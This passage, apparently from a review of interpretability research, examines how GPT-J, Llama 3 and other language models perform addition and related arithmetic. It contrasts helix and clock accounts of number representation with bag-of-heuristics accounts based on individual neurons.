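| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

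For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real vector, considerably more than the principal components have, even though those come directly from the model's own vectors. Leaving out the line makes little difference, so most of the useful information is in the circles.

The helix does worse than the principal components on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. On division it does no better than the polynomial. The equation is the most surprising case, because the answer is $a$ and a good description of the vector for $a$ should be enough. The helix is only slightly worse than the principal components there, but both fall well short of the real vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the vectors probably have structure that the helix misses. The helix is therefore a good description of what GPT-J uses to add and subtract, but a poorer one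 of everything the model represents about a number.

Several controls support the result for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, where it still beat the principal components, so it was not just fitting the numbers it had seen. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect, so having nine terms does not make the formula flexible enough to fit anything. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without any numbers ending in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

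Patching tests whether the helix is sufficient. Another experiment tested whether it is necessary. Removing only the helix's few dimensions from the vector for $a$ damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

### From two helices to one

GPT-J predicts the answer from its vector at the equals sign, so that vector has to represent 82. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum, with the same nine terms, describes this vector well. At some layers, patching in the sum's helix worked better than patching in 27 principal components.

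Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J produces the helix for the sum. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, with 448 attention heads in total. Patching 20 of the heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign. Another five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, carry a mixture of both, and are the only heads that might help to build the sum. To check these roles, Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted the 16 heads in the first two groups to the helices that matched their roles, and the set of 20 kept almost 80% of its effect.

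The MLPs matter more. Eleven of the 28, all in layers 14 to 27, account for 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. An MLP can raise the answer's logit directly, or it can produce something that later layers use. Kantamneni and Tegmark separated these effects with path patching, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route through the model. The important MLPs in layers 14 to 18 work mostly through later layers, and the helix for the sum fits their output better with each successive MLP. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the MLPs' effect on the answer is direct. The likely explanation is that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 use it to raise the logit of a particular token.

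Stolfo and colleagues had already found that GPT-J's late MLPs write the result. The new account also describes what these MLPs receive and produce, and divides them into two groups with different functions.

### One neuron in a hundred

GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each MLP, too many to patch one by one. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, which measures how a small change in the neuron would change the output. They kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the neurons across all MLPs, and set the rest to their averages. The model still completed 80% of the prompts.

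They then examined what makes these neurons respond. A neuron's preactivation is the total it computes from its input before applying its nonlinear function. When they plotted this for every pair of numbers, it rose and fell in regular waves, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They fitted each neuron with a formula built from the same ingredients as the helix:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\,t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}\,(t - d_{T,t})\right)$$

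Here $t$ stands in turn for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and $T$ for each of the four periods. The constants $c$ set how strongly the neuron responds to each line or wave, and the constants $d$ set where each wave peaks. The formula has 27 constants per neuron, while the neuron's real preactivation could take a different value for each of 10,000 sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the preactivations of the important neurons with the values from this formula and held the other neurons at their averages. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The formula also fitted the more influential neurons better, as one would expect if it describes the part of their activity that matters for addition.

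The fitted constants show the same change at layer 19. Neurons in earlier layers respond mainly to periodic functions of $a$ and $b$ separately, while those from layer 19 on respond mainly to periodic functions of $a+b$. About 700 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect on the answer, and 84% of them are at layer 19 or later.

This is good evidence that the model's neurons work with the helix, since Kantamneni and Tegmark derived the periods from the number vectors before they looked at any neurons. But about a quarter of the performance is still unexplained. The formula also includes $a+b$, so it can show that a neuron responds to the sum but not how the model computed it.

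### Why GPT-J is often wrong by ten

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong. Slightly more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Of these, 45.7% are 10 too small and 27.9% are 10 too large.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries cause these errors. In 37 + 45, the last digits add up to 12, so a model that failed to carry the 1 would answer 72 instead of 82. This mistake is impossible in 32 + 45, where there is nothing to carry. If missed carries were the cause, answers that are 10 too small should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no statistically significant difference. GPT-J may still miss some carries, but missed carries are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

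The readout from the circles is a more likely source of the errors. Across all the sums, the strongest wave in GPT-J's final logits usually had a period of 10, so when the answer was 82, the logits for 72 and 92 were also high. The calculation with four circles predicts the same two competitors. The logits also tend to slope downward from small answers to large ones. This slight bias toward smaller numbers would explain why 72 is a more common mistake than 92, and why the model does worse on larger sums.

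This explanation is also incomplete, because the cosine scores only approximate how GPT-J chooses its answer. Each late neuron supports and suppresses answers in a repeating pattern, usually with the same period that it responds to, but the patterns are too complicated to describe with simple sines and cosines.

### The missing multiplication

MLPs 14 to 18 receive helices for two numbers and produce a helix for their sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine exactly how. They suggest that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities behind the Clock. Those identities require multiplication, which GPT-J's neurons, like those in the small networks, cannot do directly. A group of neurons might approximate the product, or the MLPs might produce the same result another way.

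GPT-J may use the Pizza algorithm, which avoids this multiplication. Neurons in a Pizza network would respond to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which is mostly what Kantamneni and Tegmark found in layers 14 to 18. Their neuron results therefore fit the Pizza algorithm about as well as the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs in small networks, and the same measurement in GPT-J would help to distinguish the two algorithms.

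Either algorithm would still be a general method, so this gap matters less for the dispute with Nikankin and colleagues than it first appears. The harder problem is that each neuron, taken alone, could still be interpreted as a separate rule. The best evidence that the neurons belong to one method is that the same four periods appear in the number vectors, the neurons' inputs and the answers the neurons support. Unrelated rules would have no particular reason to share these periods, though rules based on last digits and even numbers would produce some of them.

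In an Alignment Forum post, Subhash Kantamneni finds it encouraging that GPT-J uses roughly the same algorithm as a one-layer transformer, because this suggests that findings from small models may carry over to larger ones.

### Models that write one digit at a time

GPT-J can treat 82 as a single token, but many newer models use one token for "8" and another for "2". *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, as they added three numbers of 10 or 12 digits each. This is harder in one respect, because the model writes the answer from left to right and has to know what to carry from columns it has not yet reached.

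In the last layer, the vectors fall into ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write next. Within each cluster, they separate by the amount carried. Vectors with the same column total form a continuous path through neighbouring clusters. For example, if the digits in a column add to 11, the path runs from 1 (nothing carried in) through 2 (with 1 carried in) to 3 (with 2 carried in).

A vector's position along this path depends on what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential:

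$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. If the next two columns add up to 19 and 12 and the rest are zero, $\Phi$ is 2.02 and the carry is 2. A model that estimated it as 1.99 would carry 1 and write a digit that is too small by one.

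Wen and colleagues therefore predicted that errors would cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. Errors in Qwen3-4B did cluster there, and they were rarest about halfway between whole numbers. A model with random noise of about 0.05 in its estimate of $\Phi$ explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. In a separate analysis of one digit position, 93% of the mistakes were off by one.

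They also had some causal evidence. Pushing a vector along the path changed the digit the model wrote, and vectors near a boundary needed a smaller push. In another experiment, they used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model and recalculated the digits that did not match. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Supplying the true carry raised that to 96.0%, but the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the larger source of error.

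Wen and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the helix. It supports the general idea that language models represent arithmetic quantities as positions on continuous shapes, and that changing a position changes the answer. It conflicts with the clock face on one point, because the digits 9 and 0 lie far apart in these models, with no path between them, rather than next to each other as on a circle with period 10. This separation would explain why the models rarely confuse the two.

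The disagreement may arise because the researchers examined different parts of the models. Wen and colleagues mapped the last layer, where vectors line up with the possible outputs just before the model produces a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found their circles at the number tokens and in the middle layers at the equals sign. In GPT-J, the helix for the sum describes the MLPs' output less well after layer 19. Wen and colleagues also did not test GPT-J, Pythia or Llama, or trace which components do the addition. Their findings are a reason not to assume that digit-by-digit models use a clock face, but they don't refute the account of GPT-J.

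The errors also have different causes, although they look alike. When GPT-J's answer is wrong by 10, its tens digit is off by 1, much like the mistakes in Qwen3-4B. An uncertain carry explains Qwen3-4B's mistakes well, but the test for missed carries in GPT-J found no evidence of them.

### Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Pythia's results resemble GPT-J's. In most comparisons, the helix describes its number vectors better than principal components or polynomials do, and a helix for the sum works well at the equals sign. But Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J. Their claim that the other two models use the Clock is based on the helix for the sum, without evidence about which parts build it.

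In Llama 3.1 8B even that evidence is weaker. The helix fits the input numbers, but in his post Subhash Kantamneni calls the helix for the sum a "considerably worse fit" at the equals sign. The Clock therefore describes Llama least well of the three models, although Llama is the best at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs lead it to use additional algorithms, but they did not test this. It is not obvious why gating would favour something other than the Clock. The Clock needs multiplication, and a gated MLP multiplies two values computed from its input, which GPT-J's neurons do not do.

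The helix may also have had too few circles for Llama. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that compute sums on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has no circles for 20 and 50, and leaving them out could have worsened the fit even if Llama does represent numbers on a helix.

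Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, re-examined all three models using the same 10,000 sums, plus about 3,000 multiplication problems. They fitted several shapes to the vectors at the equals sign and compared how well the data supported each. In all 338 clear-cut comparisons, the best-supported shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles. They regard this as refining the earlier account. However, the result doesn't directly test the formula with four circles, because the helix that fitted less well than the ribbon had only one circle.

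They also removed the dimensions that each shape occupied and measured how much accuracy fell, averaged over many quantities (such as the sum, its digits and the carry) and several layers. For addition, accuracy fell by 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. When they removed all the dimensions that a probe had linked to the quantity, including those of the shape, it fell by 21.5, 15.5 and 6.3 points. We can infer little from these averages about the effect of removing a whole helix at once, but Kumar and colleagues found the same order as Kantamneni and Tegmark, with the strongest evidence for these shapes in GPT-J and the weakest in Llama. Llama might rely on something else, or it might hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy has little effect.

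Kantamneni and Tegmark had another reason to think that Llama adds differently. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B had activation patterns unlike any Kantamneni and Tegmark had seen in GPT-J.

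## Llama 3 8B and 70B: neurons that act as simple rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark first found the helix in GPT-J's number vectors and then looked for neurons that use it. Nikankin and colleagues started with the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. They looked at which problems make each one fire and found that most follow a rule simple enough to state in a few words. Their work is the strongest case for a bag of heuristics. They also repeated their main tests on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 70B.

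The prompts were bare problems such as "226 – 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and any of the four basic operations. Division ignores the remainder, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The researchers gave the models no worked examples, to keep components that only read examples out of the circuit.

### Two hundred neurons per layer

The faithfulness of 0.96 for the circuit in Llama 3 8B is an average over the four operations. Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needs 20 heads and still reaches only 0.90.

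That circuit contains every MLP, so Nikankin and colleagues tested how much of each MLP the model needs. They patched the neurons from layer 16 onwards one at a time, ranked them by their effect on the answer, and replaced the activations of the low-ranking ones with their averages. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. This amounts to about 3,200 neurons across the 16 layers.

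The four sets of 3,200 neurons overlap. For an average pair of operations, the neurons in both sets make up 54% of all the neurons in the two sets combined. This means the two operations share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. Nikankin and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they conclude that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. A shared neuron may still follow one rule in addition and another in subtraction.

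### Rules that fit 226 – 68

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that fires when the second number is below 100 appears as a stripe parallel to the first number's axis. One that fires for results between 150 and 180 appears as a diagonal band, because 226 – 68, 227 – 69 and 228 – 70 all equal 158.

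They sorted the patterns into five kinds of rule. One of them, which applies only to division, covers neurons that support a few unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The other four are:

| Kind of rule | Example | Does 226 – 68 fit? | Answers the neuron supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 | Yes | Everything from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | The result is a multiple of 8 | No, 158 leaves a remainder of 6 | 192, 288, 384 and so on |
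| Digit pattern | The result ends in 8 | Yes | 148, 158, 168 and so on |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | No | 0 |

Ranges are usually 10, 30, 50 or 100 numbers wide. Modulo rules depend on the remainder after division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15. A digit pattern fixes one or more of a number's three digits, so a neuron might fire for any number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.

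The first three kinds of rule can apply to one of the two input numbers as well as to the result. For example, one neuron fires when the second number is 5 to 25 more than a multiple of 50, so it is active for 226 – 68. Knowing this about the second number doesn't narrow down the answer, since the first number could be anything, and such neurons often support no particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues call them *indirect* heuristics and think they supply information to later layers. Neurons that raise the logits of answers that fit the rule are *direct* heuristics.

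Direct heuristics can pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four neurons fire for 226 – 68 and each adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule:

| Answer | 130 to 160 | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
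| 168 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two ranges overlap only from 150 to 160, and 158 is the only number there that ends in 8. Real neurons add different amounts and sometimes fire for problems that don't fit their rules, but the model still outputs 158 as long as that number has the highest total.

This explains how partial information about a result could produce an answer, but not where that information comes from. A neuron that fires only when the result ends in 8 has to respond to 226 – 68 and 227 – 69 but not to 226 – 69, so its input must already reflect some subtraction of the last digits. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the late neurons build on features that the first MLP adds to each number, but they did not trace how a late neuron combines such features from two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain a similar step in GPT-J.

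### Matching neurons to rules

With 3,200 neurons per operation, the researchers needed an automatic way of deciding which rules a neuron follows. For the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", the procedure is:

1. Count the problems that fit the rule. There are 4,216 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and a result in this range.
2. Measure the neuron's activation on every subtraction. Because this rule is about the result, multiply each activation by the support that the neuron's output gives to the correct answer.
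3. Take the 4,216 subtractions with the highest values.
4. Count how many of these fit the rule. If at least 60% do, the neuron matches.

A neuron can match several rules. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold after estimating by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds produced. At that threshold, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the rest.

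The threshold is much stricter for rules that cover few problems, so a match with a narrow range is far better evidence than a match with a rule that covers half the problems. Results from 150 to 180 make up about 9% of the subtractions, so a neuron unrelated to the size of the result would overlap with this rule by about 9%. Half of all results are even, so a neuron unrelated to whether the result is even or odd would overlap with the rule "the result is even" by about 50%.

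The 91% also depends on how many rules are available. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same method to the 320 neurons with the largest effects on addition in Llama 3 8B. They used only rules about a single digit of the result, such as "ends in 6" or "has 3 in the tens place", and just 66 neurons matched a rule. They left out ranges, most remainders and everything about the input numbers, so this result doesn't contradict the higher figure. But a simple classifier using all 320 neurons could read each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy, so the neurons carry information about digits that is hard to see by checking them individually against rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes the stronger claim that groups of neurons form a separate circuit for each digit.

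### Removing the rules

A label describes when a neuron fires, and the neuron might still have little effect on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed all the neurons that matched a given rule, by setting their activations to zero, and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. They repeated this for every rule. The average accuracies afterwards were:

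| Problems tested | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the removed rule | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Do not fit it | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on problems that fit the rules fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, although the four averages in the table imply a drop closer to 25 points. The rules predict the damage best for addition, where accuracy fell 30 points more on fitting problems than on the others. For multiplication the gap is only 9 points, so a neuron's rule is much less useful for predicting which multiplications depend on it.

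The bag-of-heuristics account predicts this kind of partial damage, because when several rules support 158, the others can often make up for the loss of one. Nikankin and colleagues also found that some neurons do not fire for many of the problems that fit their rule, so removing those neurons does not change the model's answers to those problems.

In a second experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each problem. For 226 – 68, for example, they listed the rules that the problem fits and removed the neurons that matched those rules most closely. For comparison, they removed the same number of random neurons whose rules the problem does not fit. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons. They could thus predict which neurons matter for a problem using only its two numbers and its answer.

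This is good causal evidence that the labelled neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that each one acts as a separate rule. A neuron that does not fire for 226 – 68 contributes little to the answer, so removing it should do little harm under any account of how the model subtracts. In the small networks that add with circles, removing the neurons that support a particular answer should also damage that answer more than removing other neurons.

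Neither experiment tests whether the rules themselves are sufficient. The 200 neurons per layer are enough when they keep their real activations, which may contain more information than a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180". A direct test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts and check whether the model still answers correctly, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did in GPT-J with their formula for waves. Nikankin and colleagues did not run such a test on their rules.

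### Changing one digit of the answer

Du and colleagues ran a stricter test on the neurons. Removing important neurons can stop a model from adding, but so can many other kinds of damage. If the neurons represent properties of the result, changing them should produce a particular wrong answer.

Setting the 320 neurons they selected to zero reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while doing the same to 320 random neurons had no noticeable effect. They then used their classifier to rank the neurons by how much information they carry about each digit. To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activations when the result ends in 7.

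The model gave an answer with the chosen last digit in 81.4% of cases. The same method worked in 68.1% of cases for the tens digit but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. When Llama 3 8B made mistakes in the last digit, pushing it towards the right digit corrected 213 of 388 answers. This shows that a small change to these neurons can often correct a mistake, but it isn't a way to make the model better at addition, since the researchers had to know the right digit in advance.

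Success varied widely with the digits involved. Results ending in 0 were easy to change to end in 1 (98.6%), 2 (95.2%) or 9 (93.4%), but hard to change to end in 4 (29.9%) or 5 (37.4%). A circle with period 10 could explain this pattern, since 9 and 1 are next to 0 and 5 is directly opposite. There would be no obvious reason for it if "ends in 0" and "ends in 4" were unrelated rules. Du and colleagues suggest a connection with the helix but did not investigate it.

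### When the model is wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail on a problem because too few rules apply, or because the rules that apply give too little support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong.

On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the problems it got right. But their total support for the correct answer, which combines how strongly each neuron fired with how much its output favours that answer, was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because its neurons promote the right answer too weakly, rather than because too few of them match the problem.

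This result is tentative because it rests on a small difference across 100 problems. Nikankin and colleagues also measured the support for the right answer but not for wrong answers. The model writes 168 instead of 158 when the logit for 168 is higher, which can happen because support for 158 is weak or support for 168 is unusually strong. They also didn't report what the wrong answers were. If most were off by 10, as in GPT-J, this would suggest that the neurons for last digits were working and those for size were not.

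### From 8 billion to 70 billion parameters

On the same kind of prompt, the four models differed greatly in accuracy:

| Operation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Subtraction | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Multiplication | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Division | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| All problems | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

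The 70B model is no better than the 8B model at addition, slightly better at subtraction, much better at multiplication and considerably worse at division. Its overall score is lower than the 8B model's because of division. (The last row counts every problem equally, and multiplication has little weight because few of the products are small enough to be a single token.) Nikankin and colleagues do not explain the weak division. A bare "2 ÷ 3 =" does not specify that the remainder should be ignored, so the 70B model may have lost points by starting to write a fraction or a decimal, rather than by being worse at division.

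The division scores also make GPT-J and Pythia look better at arithmetic than they are. In about half of the division problems, the first number is smaller than the second and the answer is 0, so a model that always answered 0 would score about 0.5. GPT-J's addition score of 0.23 is far below the 0.805 that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured with smaller numbers and a longer prompt.

The arithmetic circuit has the same layout in Llama 3 8B and 70B. In both models, a small share of the neurons in later MLPs is enough to produce the answer, and removing the neurons whose rules fit a problem hurts performance much more than removing others. Probes can first read the answer about halfway through each model, at layer 16 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 39 of 80 in the 70B model.

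Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the 70B model has a "more sophisticated" bag of heuristics, perhaps because of its size and modern training. Their evidence is that removing the matching neurons had a stronger effect in the 70B model than in GPT-J and Pythia. But the 8B model also differs from those two, although it is close to them in size. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a difference between the Llama models and the older ones than of an effect of going from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

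Nikankin and colleagues do not report how many of the 70B model's neurons match a rule, how many different rules it has, or how reliably its neurons fire when their rules apply. They also analysed mistakes only in the 8B model. It is therefore unclear whether the larger model has more rules, more precise rules or just more neurons for each rule. Multiplication would be the best operation for comparing the two models, since accuracy rises from 0.84 in the 8B model to 0.99 in the 70B model, while they are equally accurate at addition.

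The results suggest that the 70B model extends the 8B model's simple rules rather than replacing them, because neurons that match such rules still affect its answers. The larger model could also use a second mechanism, since nobody has shown that these neurons account for its improvement at multiplication.

Du and colleagues' results also leave the question open. By changing selected neurons, they made the answer end in a digit of their choice in 49.4% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B, 81.4% in the 8B model and 42.3% in the 70B model, so success does not rise or fall steadily with size. The low figure for the 70B model could mean that it spreads information about each digit over more neurons, but this is uncertain because Du and colleagues report changing 50 neurons in that model in one place and 640 in another.

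### Symbols, words and code

All these results come from problems written in symbols, but a model may get a problem right in one form and wrong in another. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as short word problems and as Python code. On multiplication the differences were large:

| Model | Symbols | Word problems | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
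| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

The 1B model has some ability to multiply that it does not use when a problem is written in bare symbols. It might have a separate circuit for code, or it might use the same neurons in every format but activate them correctly only in some formats.

Stolfo and colleagues had already found some evidence that GPT-J uses shared components for arithmetic with digits and with number words. They ranked the 4,096 values in the output of an MLP by their effect on the answer, once for each kind of problem. Half of the top 400 were the same in both rankings, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The overlap between arithmetic and retrieving a number from the prompt was only 22% to 23%.

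Naganna and colleagues ranked individual neurons in the Llama models by importance, separately for each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap between formats was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as they added less important ones.

In Llama 3 8B, these shared neurons restored nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers took the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while removing random ones had little effect. The two smaller models showed the same trends. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results apply only to the late MLPs. The models may still use different components to find the two numbers in a story and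 in a line of code.

Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model answered correctly in another format but wrongly in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the correct run into the incorrect one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction, and copying larger sets corrected 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

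Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment shows that these neurons can write the answer in either format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already worked out the answer. The failure could start earlier, for example in the attention heads that bring the numbers to the last token.

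Neurons shared across formats also don't always follow the same rule in each one. Naganna and colleagues matched the shared neurons to rules using the 60% threshold, then grouped the rules into families, such as "range of the result" or "digit pattern in an input number". In Llama 3 8B, the families assigned to a neuron in two formats overlapped by 75% on average. Only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, although this was far more than chance would produce. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Some of the disagreement may come from the threshold, since a neuron whose overlap with a rule drops from 61% to 59% loses its label despite barely changing.

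For addition, exact agreement rises with size, from 36.0% in the 1B model to 44.3% in the 3B model and 53.9% in the 8B model. When the problems are written in symbols, rule families that concern the result account for 56% of the labels on shared neurons in the 1B model, 76% in the 3B model and 79% in the 8B model. The smallest model has relatively more neurons that respond to the input numbers. This is the closest thing so far to a measurement of how the mixture of rules changes with size, but depth complicates the comparison. Probes cannot reliably read the answer in the 1B model until the second-to-last layer, so very few layers remain for neurons that respond to a finished result.

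## Llama 3.1 8B: one set of neurons for several kinds of addition

Nikankin and colleagues identified their neurons using plainly arithmetic problems. "What month is six months after August?" is less obviously arithmetic, but a model could answer it by adding 6 to 8, August's place in the year. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B does this. It computes 14, largely with neurons it also uses for "6+8=", and then converts 14 to February.

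A different mechanism had seemed plausible. One-layer networks that learn to add modulo 113 use a circle with 113 positions, so a language model might answer questions about months using a circle with 12. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B do represent the days of the week and the months in order around a circle. The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and replaced the vector for "Monday" with an average vector that differed only in its position on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector for another day.

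The circle therefore encodes the question's starting day. But a model could read the day from a circle and still do the addition some other way.

### Mistakes after December

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about months (up to 24 months ahead), weekdays (up to 14 days) and times on a 24-hour clock (up to 48 hours). They also gave it plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model got 97% of the sums right, but only 65% of the questions about months and 71% of those about weekdays and hours. For questions no more than one cycle ahead, it got 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

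The model's mistakes are a first sign that it does not rotate around a circle of months. On such a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" are both turns of 120° and should be equally difficult. But Llama answered every question correctly when the result fell in the same year, and only 55% when it fell after December. For hours, accuracy was 100% before midnight and 61% after it. Larger offsets may explain part of this gap, since a question about 20 months ahead always passes December. But the model also made mistakes with offsets of 12 months or less, all on questions that cross into the next year.

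### Swapping part of a vector

To find where the model combines the month with the offset, Feucht and colleagues needed to change one of them without changing the other. Ordinary activation patching is too crude for this, because the vector at the last token may contain both. They used distributed alignment search, which comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method learns a subspace, a small set of directions within the vector, and swaps only what lies along those directions:

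$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_o + R\left(R^T\mathbf{h}_c - R^T\mathbf{h}_o\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $\mathbf{h}_c$ is the vector from another prompt. Both have 4,096 dimensions. The columns of $R$ are the learned directions, at most 8 for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums. The term $R^T\mathbf{h}_o$ gives the original vector's components along those directions, and the formula replaces them with the other vector's components.

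Suppose the original prompt asks which month is two months after April, and the other asks which is six months after October. The right answers are June and April. If the subspace holds only the starting month, the swap should produce December, two months after October. If it holds only the offset, the swap should produce October, six months after April. If it holds the result, the swap should produce April. With the model frozen, training adjusts $R$ until the swaps give the expected answer as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested on another 512.

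They repeated the search before and after the MLP in every layer. The biggest change came at layer 18, where the swaps had these success rates:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

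Just after the layer 18 MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points. The model represents the two inputs separably before this MLP and the result after it, so the MLP probably does much of the addition. The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the attention heads in layer 18 seem to bring in the starting month.

For plain sums, the two numbers are much harder to separate even before the MLP. Earlier layers may have started to combine them, in which case layer 18 does less of the combining for "6+8=" than for the question about August.

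A search like this can find directions that control the answer but don't have that role when the model runs normally, and testing on new prompts does not rule this out. Four separate searches found the same change at the same layer, which is more convincing. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to find the circle of months. The probes found it in layer after layer at the token for the starting month, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the result first appeared.

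### From 14 to February and back

If Llama adds 6 and 8 when it answers the question about August, its vector after layer 18 should contain the same result as its vector for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping vectors between the tasks, using the directions they had learned for both tasks' results.

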